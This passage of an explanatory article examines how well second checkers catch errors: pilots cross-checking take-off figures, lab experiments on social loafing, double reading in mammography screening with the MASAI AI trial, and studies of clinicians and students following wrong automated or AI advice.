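5. **The pilots compare a speed that depends mainly on weight.** The laptop had given 225 knots and the aircraft's computer gave 265. A difference of three knots or more should have sent them back to the calculation. The captain hesitated and then said "yes". He may have been relying on memory, and both numbers begin with 2 and end with 5.

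Between the second and fourth checks, the captain read out the speeds he had entered in the aircraft's computer, and the first officer compared them with the flight plan. They matched because both sets came from the same wrong calculation. This check could catch a typing mistake by the captain, but not the first officer's earlier mistake.

The captain called for the first officer to raise the nose at the calculated speed of 145 knots, which was 16 knots too low. The aircraft did not lift off, and its tail struck the runway. The captain then selected full power, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway before it became airborne. It hit a light and several antennas. The crew dumped fuel over the bay and returned to the airport to land.

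The crew were not late. They had left the terminal seven minutes early, and they had gone through the checks in about three minutes.

If each of the five checks had independently missed one wrong weight in ten, only one wrong weight in 100,000 would have passed all five. But the same interruptions affected the first two checks. In the fourth, the captain could compare only the numbers the first officer said aloud, and the first officer already believed the weight was 362.9. That belief primed the check, even though each number was supposed to come from a different place.

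Both pilots told investigators that before the accident they had expected a colleague to catch any error in the laptop calculation. The first officer had noticed that one of the laptop's results looked high and meant to look into it, but other tasks distracted him, and he believed that a later check would reveal any mistake. This reliance on others resembles social loafing, though distraction alone could explain much of what happened.

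They had some reason to trust the checks, since both had seen them catch wrong entries on earlier flights, which then took off normally and left no accident report. The accident shows that a wrong weight can pass all five checks, but not that this happens often. The ATSB found at least one serious event a year worldwide involving wrong take-off figures in the two decades to 2009. It thought the true number might be higher, and nobody knows how many wrong weights crews caught in those years.

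The wrong weight also did not stand out. In the previous two months, the four pilots on board had flown aircraft with take-off weights from about 150 to 370 tonnes, and they had seen speeds similar to the wrong ones on the same type of aircraft. They said the figures had become "just numbers". A nurse calculating doses for children of very different sizes has the same difficulty. Most of the weight errors the first officer had met before were in the last digits, so he usually looked at the right-hand side of the number, which was the wrong place to find this error.

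The airline did not require what would have been the most independent check that night. The flight carried a second captain and first officer so that the crew could rest on the 14-hour journey. The second captain had a habit of checking the take-off calculation, sometimes by doing it himself on the other laptop. This time, the cockpit was too crowded for him to reach the laptop. If he had typed in the weight from the aircraft's computer, he would almost certainly have got different speeds, because he was unlikely to hit the same wrong key.

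### Flying with one pilot

A direct way to measure the value of a second pilot would be to fly without one. Manufacturers and regulators have considered this for large airliners, and European research has looked at two versions. In the more modest one, two pilots handle take-off and landing, but only one stays at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. In the second version, a single pilot flies the whole way. According to EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, the reasons for studying smaller crews included technological progress and the needs of the industry.

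In 2025 EASA concluded that an equivalent level of safety between one-pilot and two-pilot crews "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, as AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports. The research included a formal risk assessment and simulator experiments covering both normal flights and equipment failures.

This is a reason to keep two pilots, but weaker evidence about checking than it may seem. The agency found that nobody had shown one pilot to be as safe as two, but it didn't measure how much more dangerous one pilot would be. A regulator can reasonably demand proof before letting airlines remove a safeguard, even if it can't say how many accidents the safeguard prevents.

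The second pilot does much more than check. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists four risks that the researchers could not adequately reduce. One was the loss of cross-checking, and the other three were that the only pilot might become incapacitated, tired or drowsy. A second pilot who never caught an error would still be valuable if he could land the aircraft after the other pilot had a heart attack. The second pilot also talks to controllers, reads checklists and programs the flight computer, so the pilot flying the aircraft has fewer tasks and probably makes fewer mistakes.

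To isolate the effect of checking, researchers would have to keep both pilots in the simulator and vary only whether the second one checks the first. The second pilot would handle the radio and be ready to take over in both versions. Comparing one pilot with two changes the checking, the radio work and the backup all at once.

Checking also takes less extra staff time on an airline flight than in a hospital, where the second nurse has to leave other patients. The second pilot is already on board for other reasons, so his checks can be worthwhile even if each one catches few errors. But checking one item takes his attention away from others. On one of Berman's flights, a captain called for a checklist as the aircraft taxied towards a runway intersection, and the first officer looked down to read it just when both pilots should have been looking outside.

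## Blinded and unblinded second checks in the laboratory and in mammogram reading

In a laboratory, researchers can give the same task to one person or to two and record exactly what each person checks. They can't easily remove the second checker on a ward or in an airliner to see what changes. Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have run a series of these laboratory experiments, some with partners working at the same time and some with partners taking turns.

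### Two people watching the same system

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek gave people several simultaneous tasks, including watching an automated system and cross-checking its decisions. Some did this monitoring alone, and others shared it with a partner. Some of those with partners expected the experimenter to judge only the team's result, and the rest expected individual feedback at the end.

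Among people working with a partner, those who expected no individual feedback made fewer cross-checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek combined both partners' catches, these pairs did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback found about as many failures as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

It is surprising that a 25 percent loss could wipe out the whole benefit. If one person working alone finds 60 percent of failures, two people who each find a quarter fewer, or 45 percent, will together find about 70 percent, provided their misses are independent. The pair does no better than one person only if a person alone finds about 89 percent or more, or if the partners tend to miss the same failures. A small experiment may also fail to detect a modest advantage.

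That last problem affected an earlier experiment, described in Cymek, Jahn and Manzey's *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). Its 36 participants, nearly all students, played operators in a chemical plant's control room. A program reported the state of a reaction chamber, such as "temperature high", and what it was about to do. To check the program, a participant had to open two instrument readings while also doing mental arithmetic and changing the plant's coolant. Partners were separated by a partition and could not talk, and they knew that only their joint result would count.

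The program made 144 decisions in 48 minutes. On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of them, and people with a partner checked 85, again about 25 percent fewer. Together, the two partners covered 125. If each had checked as many as the solo operators did, and chosen which ones independently, they would have covered about 137, so the second person added 13 decisions to the total instead of 25. The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to tell a modest advantage from none. The experiment also measured only effort, because the program never made a mistake.

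Most of the pairs' advantage came in the first eight minutes. After that, solo operators checked slightly more as the session went on, while those in pairs checked slightly less. The two groups reported similar motivation.

### What individual feedback requires

Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) had already tested individual feedback in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*. People with partners checked the automation less than people working alone and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. The effect was weaker when people with partners expected the researchers to tell them afterwards how they had performed individually.

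In these experiments, people worked harder because they expected feedback, even before they had received any. This fits the free-rider explanation, in which a person makes less effort when her partner will catch the errors she misses and so hide that she missed them. But the sessions were short, and a nurse who gets no feedback on her checks for months may stop expecting any.

Accurate feedback also requires knowing which errors were there to find. Recording each nurse's answer separately reveals an error only when the two disagree, so if both miss the same error, the record looks the same as two correct checks. Cymek describes airport security scanners that insert fake threats into X-ray images of luggage. This is meant to make threats less rare, because people often miss what they seldom see, but the fake threats could also show which screener missed a threat known to be there.

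### Checking one after the other

A nurse's second check usually comes after the first nurse has finished, so experiments in which people check in turn are closer to nursing practice. Cymek and Manzey (2022) ran two of these in a simulated chemical plant, where participants did quality control alongside two other tasks. In one experiment the second checker did not see the first checker's ratings (a **blinded** check), and in the other the second checker saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner (an **unblinded** check).

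Blinded second checkers worked as hard as people checking alone, but unblinded ones checked substantially less and found fewer defects. The unblinded checkers did not put the saved effort into the task that was theirs alone, so they weren't simply moving their attention to where it was needed more. Even so, pairs checked more chemicals and found more defects than one person in both experiments.

The first checker's reliability seems to affect how carefully the second one checks. Cymek cites an experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people checked a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer had been highly reliable, but not when that reviewer had been less reliable. In a simulated inspection of copper parts, telling second inspectors that their colleague was highly experienced made no difference. They could see that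 this colleague had found only 66 percent of the flaws, which probably influenced them more than the description did.

Blinding can't fully explain who loafs. In the 2016 monitoring experiment, partners couldn't see each other's checks either, and they still checked less than people working alone. Perhaps people skip checks more readily when the system they are watching is almost always right. The early-career nurses in Westbrook's trial also seem to have caught fewer errors as first checkers than when checking alone, although their checks were supposed to be independent.

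### Searching images for a rare target

In 2024 Cymek published two experiments designed to resemble mammogram reading. Participants searched grainy images for the letter E while ignoring the similar letter F. Each image was blurred except under a small window that participants moved across it, so the computer could record how much they inspected and for how long. Only 32 of the 320 images contained targets, 36 in all. A coloured frame warned participants when they were taking too long.

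Some participants worked alone, some believed they were the first of two inspectors, and some believed they were the second. Their computers were not really connected, and Cymek combined the first and second inspectors' results afterwards.

In the blinded experiment, inspectors in a pair spent about as long on each image as people working alone. In the unblinded experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were correct for every target in the first 240 images and then stopped appearing, as if a reliable colleague had suddenly become tired or distracted.

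| Inspector | Seconds per image | Targets found | False alarms in 320 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blinded experiment** | | | |
| One person alone | 8.0 | 40% | 1.6 |
| Pair combined | 15.3 | 71% | 3.0 |
| **Unblinded experiment** | | | |
| One person alone | 7.6 | 36% | 1.6 |
| First inspector | 8.9 | 44% | 3.8 |
| Second inspector | 7.0 | 34% | 0.4 |
| Pair combined | 16.0 | 67% | 4.3 |

(For the unblinded experiment, the share of targets found covers only the last 80 images, which had no marks.)

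The blinded pairs found 71 percent of the targets, slightly more than the 64 percent expected of two independent people who each find 40 percent. This is because inspectors in pairs did a little better individually than people working alone, finding 50 percent as first inspectors and 46 percent as second, though these differences could be due to chance. At those rates, a pair whose misses were independent would find 73 percent. The actual result is close to that, so the partners missed the same targets about as often as chance alone would produce.

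In the unblinded experiment, second inspectors spent 21 percent less time on each image than first inspectors, partly because first inspectors spent longer than people working alone. They may have done so because they knew that a colleague would see their marks. Second inspectors spent only 8 percent less time than people working alone, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the experiment did not clearly find social loafing. Second inspectors did agree less strongly than first inspectors that they had worked as hard as they would have alone (5.2 against 6.1 on a seven-point scale), though this difference just missed significance. Cymek takes the lower rating as a sign that they deliberately put in less effort.

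When the marks disappeared, second inspectors found 34 percent of the targets, close to the 36 percent that people working alone found. So relying on a good partner had not clearly made them careless by the time the partner failed. But with 19 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in detection.

It also left out the most important case for an unblinded check, in which the first person marks some targets and misses others, because the scripted partner marked everything or nothing. A real second inspector might look at the marks and hurry past the rest of the image. But the real first inspectors found fewer than half of the targets, and a second inspector who noticed this might have searched harder.

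The false alarms are also hard to interpret. Second inspectors made far fewer than anyone else, perhaps because they had learned from the correct marks what a real target looks like. But Cymek counted a false mark by either inspector as the pair's, while a real second inspector could have removed her partner's false marks. A real unblinded pair might therefore make fewer than 4.3 false alarms.

### Why loafing did not cancel the benefit

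In an unblinded check, the first inspector doesn't seem to reduce their effort, so the second check helps unless the second inspector finds nothing. Suppose the first inspector finds 44 percent of the targets and the second, at full effort, finds 36 percent of those that remain. Together they find 64 percent. If the second inspector makes less effort and finds a quarter fewer, they still find 59 percent together.

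When both people make less effort because they share the task, the result depends on how many errors each would find alone. In the table below, each partner finds a quarter fewer errors than a person working alone, and their misses are independent.

| One person alone finds | Each loafing partner finds | The pair finds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 51% |
| 70% | 53% | 77% |
| 95% | 71% | 92% |

The pair still does better than one person if the task is hard, because one person leaves many errors for the other to find. If one careful person would catch nearly everything, a second can add little, and two people who trust each other can do worse than one alone. Cymek likewise recommends a second checker mainly where individuals perform far below the desired level, where misses do much more harm than false alarms, and where people have no competing tasks.

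These calculations assume that the pair catches every error that either person finds. In practice, a second checker can talk the first one out of a correct objection, and a pair that disagrees needs some way to decide who is right.

### Two radiologists and one mammogram

Breast cancer screening offers a better record of missed errors than a hospital ward does. In many programmes, two radiologists examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). If they miss a cancer, it may cause symptoms before her next appointment. Doctors call a cancer an **interval cancer** if they diagnose it after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of missed cancers, because some interval cancers were too small to see at the time of screening, and some cancers that radiologists overlooked grow too slowly to be diagnosed before the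 next screening.

Cancers are rare in screening, at about three to five per 1,000 women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from the German programme for 2011 to 2016, when screening caught only about 70 percent of cancers despite double reading.

Studies comparing one reader with two have had mixed results. Cymek reports that Anttinen and colleagues (1993) and Brown and colleagues (1996) found that double reading detected slightly more cancers, while Denton and Field (1997) found no difference. Taplin and colleagues (2000) found that double reading detected more cancers, but that a high rate of false alarms outweighed the gain. None of these researchers measured how long each radiologist searched, so they could not tell whether loafing reduced the benefit.

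False alarms matter more in mammogram screening than in the laboratory. Cymek's blinded pairs found about 11 more targets than one person did and made only 1.4 more false alarms. Nearly all the women screened are healthy, so if radiologists call back even a slightly larger share of them for further tests, they can add more false alarms than cancer detections.

The rule for settling disagreements therefore matters as much as the number of readers. Imagine 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. Each radiologist spots 70 percent of the cancers and wrongly suspects 3 percent of the healthy women, independently of the other. A third radiologist, who settles disagreements, makes the right decision 80 percent of the time. (All these figures are invented.)

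| Who is called back | Cancers found | Healthy women called back |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone a single radiologist suspects | 42 | 298 |
| Anyone either of two radiologists suspects | 55 | 587 |
| Only those both radiologists suspect | 29 | 9 |
| Those both suspect, plus disputed cases the third radiologist upholds | 50 | 125 |

Depending on the decision rule, adding a second radiologist either nearly doubles the false alarms or almost eliminates them. With a third radiologist to decide, the programme finds more cancers than a single reader would and calls back fewer healthy women, but it misses five cancers that one of the first two had correctly spotted. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the version of this arrangement used in German screening, where two radiologists read each examination independently and a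 consensus conference or an arbitrator may then make the final decision.

### Whether blinding the second radiologist helps

The laboratory experiments suggest that an unblinded second reader will search less and raise fewer false alarms. Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) compared blinded and unblinded second readings of mammograms in a screening programme in the south of the Netherlands. According to Cymek, blinded reading had a marginal advantage in detection and produced slightly more false alarms.

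This is roughly what we would expect if seeing the first result makes the second radiologist more likely to agree with it. She misses a few cancers she might have found by herself, but raises fewer mistaken objections. Two blinded readers also disagree more often, so the people who settle disputes have more work and their judgement matters more.

Neither method was clearly better in Cymek's experiments. On the last 80 images, blinded pairs found 70 percent of the targets and unblinded pairs found 67 percent. But Cymek tested the two methods in separate experiments, and in the unblinded one the second inspectors never saw their real partner's marks. The Dutch study is more relevant to screening, though a marginal advantage in one region is not a strong reason for every programme to change.

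### The MASAI trial

If a second radiologist finds only some additional cancers but has to read every image, software might take over part of the job. Researchers tested this in MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial within Sweden's national screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

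Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination independently, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The program also helped the radiologists look for cancers. About 90 percent of these examinations had only one human reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

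The table shows the main results. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, counting interval cancers as missed. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. The figures for cancers found at screening come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
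|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29 percent more cancers in the AI group (interval 9 to 51 percent), with no significant increase in false alarms. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2 percent, about what the reading rule would produce, since reading 90 of every 100 examinations once and 10 twice takes 110 readings instead of 200.

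The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if its rate was no more than 20 percent higher than that of double reading. The observed rate was 12 percent lower, with a confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so AI-supported reading passed by a narrow margin. The trial does not show that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers, because the difference between about 82 women with AI-supported reading and 93 with double reading could easily be due to chance.

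The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), and fewer of these were larger than two centimetres (38 against 48). These numbers are encouraging but small, and Gommers and colleagues presented them as descriptive.

The increase in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks. Radiologists in the AI group found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, those that appeared in the next two years, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms in that time, we would expect a fall of about 1.4. Most of them probably would not have, so finding them raised sensitivity without lowering the interval cancer rate.

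Finding these cancers early may still save lives, but some might never have caused trouble, and those women would have been treated unnecessarily. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the panel takes as a sign of genuine benefit. Later screening rounds would be a better test, because if radiologists in the AI group simply found the cancers sooner, they should find fewer the next time.

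### What replaced the second radiologist

MASAI is good evidence that a screening programme can drop the second radiologist for most women if it adds this software. It doesn't show that the software does the second radiologist's job, because the researchers made three changes at once: they removed one radiologist from most examinations, gave the remaining one computer support, and used the software's scores to decide which examinations still needed two radiologists. The trial also had no group in which one radiologist worked without AI, so it can't show how many cancers the second radiologist had been catching.

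In low-scoring examinations, the second radiologist may catch very few cancers that the first missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a separate retrospective study of the version of Transpara used in MASAI, reports that 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. Suppose the same held for 1,000 women in whom double reading finds five cancers. About 100 women would score 10 and have 4.4 of the cancers, while the other 900 would have 0.6. A second reading of those 900 examinations would help only when the first radiologist had missed one of these rare cancers, so removing it would do little harm whether or not the first radiologist had help from the computer.

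The software in MASAI helped partly by identifying which examinations most needed a second person. This is similar to ISMP's advice to reserve a second nurse's check for the most dangerous drugs.

The software may also flag cancers that people overlook. In the same retrospective study, 45 percent of interval cancers had scored 10. Only about a tenth of all examinations in MASAI scored that high, so if the software tended to miss the same cancers as radiologists, we would expect far fewer interval cancers to score 10. But a high score doesn't mean that a radiologist would have found the cancer, because she would still have had to see something suspicious in the image and decide to call the woman back.

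Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, compared software with a second radiologist more directly. Every examination could be read by two radiologists and an AI system, so the researchers could compare different combinations of readers on the same women. The radiologists did not see the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. An examination with a high enough AI risk score went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it.

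*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that when AI replaced the second radiologist, one radiologist and the AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists (interval 0 to 9 percent more). The AI served as a blinded second reader, and people still discussed the cases it flagged. The AI alone found 2 percent fewer cancers than two radiologists (interval 7 percent fewer to 4 percent more).

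In MASAI the radiologists could see the AI's output, which might have helped them notice a faint abnormality or misled them with a wrong suggestion. A Korean study, AI-STREAM, suggests that such support helps on balance when only one radiologist reads each examination. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, an increase of about 14 percent, and did not call back significantly more women. The 14 percent comes from a different country and program, so we can't subtract it from MASAI's 29 percent to isolate the effect of removing a radiologist.

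MASAI's results may not hold elsewhere because the researchers used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced. Gommers said in a statement quoted by The Straits Times that the study did not support replacing health professionals with AI, although it might justify using AI to reduce their workload. At least one radiologist still read every woman's mammograms in the trial, and the researchers did not test having a radiologist only approve the AI's decision.

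## Experiments on people who check a machine's recommendation

Trials such as MASAI measure how people and software perform together over thousands of mostly correct outputs. To test how well people catch a machine's mistakes, researchers usually plant mistakes or select cases the machine got wrong.

A person checking a machine can make two kinds of error. In an **omission error**, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a **commission error**, the person follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. Suppose the boy's morphine pump has an alarm for unsafe rates, and the alarm fails to sound at 15 millilitres an hour. A nurse who relies on the alarm and doesn't notice the rate makes an omission error. If she enters a wrong rate because the pump's calculator gave it, she makes a commission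 error.

### A simulated flight with and without an aid

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied both kinds of error in a simple flight simulation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 of these events in a little over an hour.

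Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so they could catch every failure by looking at another part of the same screen.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
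|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 is what remains after subtracting the other two rows from the total.)

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

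The aid still improved the overall score, because it was right far more often than it was wrong. Students without it were busy with the joystick and missed about 16 of the 88 ordinary events, while students with it missed only five. The aid therefore helped students get about 11 more events right, but led them to get about six others wrong. If students had kept behaving the same way, the aid could have failed on about one event in five before their average score fell to that of students without it.

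But an average gives every event equal weight. If one of the unannounced events had been an engine fire and the others routine position reports, the students with the aid would have been in more danger despite their better score.

A student who followed the aid every time would have got 88 events right. Having a person check the aid therefore added less than one correct event in 100. If the aided students had used the aid's correct announcements and watched for its failures as closely as the unaided students watched the same events, they would have got about 95 right.

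The same figures show how much the students' misses depended on the aid's. Students without the aid missed 3 percent of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students with it missed 41 percent. (Skitka's discussion says they caught 65 percent, but an average of 2.44 misses out of six means they caught 59 percent.) A miss rate of 41 percent is 39 percent of the way from independence, at 3 percent, to certain failure, at 100 percent. This lies between THERP's moderate and high levels of dependence.

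Overestimating the aid doesn't explain these errors, because students thought on average that it announced 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. They also steered no better than students without the aid, so the attention they saved on the gauges didn't obviously help them do anything else better.

### A second person and an instruction to verify

Skitka's group then tested whether a second person would catch what the first one missed. They recruited 144 students to fly the simulation, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. All of them used an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, and both students were responsible for watching the gauges and the map.

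On average, the crews made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of six, with no significant difference between pairs and individuals. If a person working alone missed 31 percent of the unannounced events (1.85 of six), two independent people would both miss about 10 percent (0.6 of six). The experiment was large enough to detect a drop from 1.85 errors to 0.6, but it could easily have missed a drop of half an error.

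The experiment also made the second person's job hard. The co-pilot had 75 multiplication exercises to work on during the flights, and could tell the pilot about a problem but could not press the button. The participants were students who had practised for a few minutes, while airline pilots train for years in dividing up these duties.

A parallel simulator study with pilots at NASA Ames also found automation bias in two-person crews, according to Skitka. But no pilots flew alone for comparison, so the study can't show whether having a second pilot helped.

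The researchers also varied what they told the students. They told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and told another group that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

| Training | Commission errors out of six |
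|---|---|
| Told that they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify | 3.31 |
| Told that they must verify, and taught about the two errors | 2.59 |

Only the lesson about the errors made a significant difference. Neither the order to verify nor the on-screen prompt had a detectable effect. The prompt appeared with both right and wrong instructions, so it gave the students no reason to doubt any particular one.

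Even after the lesson, students followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions and made as many omission errors as the others. The difference between the two kinds of error makes sense, because a wrong instruction prompts a wary person to check the gauges. When the aid misses an event, nothing prompts the person to look, so avoiding omission errors takes constant attention.

### Failing to look and looking without noticing

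A person might follow a machine's wrong instruction because she never looks at the gauges, or because she looks at them but trusts the machine more. Skitka tested the second explanation by giving 70 students both sources of information. The students imagined flying an aircraft with engine trouble. The flight computer indicated that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each of which stated how reliable the two sources were.

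On average, the students showed no preference for the computer. They usually followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they split about evenly. Skitka concludes that people in the flight simulation probably made commission errors because they didn't check the gauges. A written story is a weak test of this, though, because it states the contradiction outright and gives the students nothing else to do.

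People can also look in the right place and still miss the problem. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. The students uncovered each image bit by bit with the mouse, as in the letter-search experiments.

Half of the students worked alone. The others checked boards after an industrial robot arm had supposedly inspected them and marked the defects in red. The robot's marks were correct for the first 240 images, but in the last 80 it missed five of 24 defects. (It never really inspected anything, and the researchers had prepared the marks beforehand.)

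Students working with the robot found 3.3 of the five defects on average, while students working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups spent the same time on each image and uncovered about 90 percent of its surface. They also reported similar effort and felt equally responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw.

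This makes inattention hard to detect. A hospital or factory can record how long a person spends on each check, but in this experiment those records would have looked the same whether or not the person was paying attention.

The evidence is fairly thin, with only five defects and about 20 people in each group. The difference was only just significant, and apparently only in a one-sided test for a drop. Cymek later ran a similar experiment with a supposed human partner, and once the partner's marks stopped, second inspectors did about as well as people working alone. The results could differ because people treat robots differently from colleagues, or by chance.

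The robot and the person together still did much better than either alone. The robot missed 5 of the 96 defects, and people working alone missed about 20 percent. Assuming the students left the robot's correct marks in place, each team missed about 1.7 defects. It would have missed 0.8 if the students had been as attentive as people working alone.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The students in these experiments could have caught every mistake by looking carefully, but a doctor who gets a wrong suggestion about a scan often has nothing reliable to check it against and must use her own judgement.

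In a well-known study from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. An AI system supposedly suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms they rated correctly:

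| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But this comparison can't show how much of the difference the suggestions caused, because it doesn't include ratings of the same mammograms without a suggestion. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions might have been harder to rate.

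In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections from 21 images, and a fictitious AI gave the wrong diagnosis for three. Participants were less accurate on those three than on the other 18 even before they saw the AI's advice. After seeing it, the gap widened, but their accuracy across all 21 images rose from 64 to 75 percent.

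To measure the effect of wrong advice, researchers need to know what doctors would have answered without it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports these answers for 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from a system built on a language model, with citations to medical sources, and could revise their own. Readers can use the published counts of changed answers to separate the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong.

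| AI's answer | Physicians' answers | Correct before seeing it | Correct after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 71% | 83% |

As in the flight simulation, the aid improved average performance but worsened performance on the cases it got wrong. Physicians gained 16 points when it was right and lost 18 when it was wrong, but it was right seven times as often. By these counts, the AI alone answered 87.5 percent of the questions correctly, more than the physicians did with its help.

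The physicians and the AI also tended to get the same questions wrong. The AI was wrong on 9 percent of the questions that a physician had answered correctly alone, and on 20 percent of those that a physician had got wrong. So the AI made mistakes more often on the questions where a physician was less able to catch them.

This overlap can make people look more obedient than they are. In Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A program that suggested diagnoses ran during every consultation, but the researchers hid its suggestions in a random subset.

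When the suggestion was wrong and visible, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time. When it was wrong and hidden, they still gave it 38.8 percent of the time. A study without the hidden suggestions might have blamed the AI for all of the matching errors, when most of them would have happened anyway. The remaining 17-point difference was not statistically significant. Across all consultations, the correct diagnosis was among the doctors' answers 74.6 percent of the time with the AI and 62.3 percent without it. (The company that makes the program is among the authors' affiliations.)

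Researchers can also change the advice and keep the cases the same. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

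Physicians given error-free recommendations ranked the right diagnosis first 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.1 percent for those given the flawed set. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, and those were no harder than the others, accuracy on them fell to about 62 percent. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger than these figures suggest. The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether physicians given the flawed set did worse than they would have alone.

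Less experienced people may be easier to mislead. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students' accuracy rose about as much when the AI was right (13.0 points) but fell twice as much when it was wrong (9.6 points).

### When poor advice did no measurable harm

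Doctors don't always do worse with poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that recommends how much fluid and blood-pressure-raising medication to give patients with sepsis. Using the records of 6,928 patients, they estimated that following the system's recommendations would have led to better outcomes than the treating doctors' decisions. But this estimated advantage disappeared for some groups of complex patients, such as those with abnormal results in several organ systems.

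The researchers then gave six complex cases to 228 critical care physicians in the United States. Each physician decided one case without advice and the others with one randomly assigned form of advice. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

| Advice | Best treatment chosen | If the physician had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
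| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

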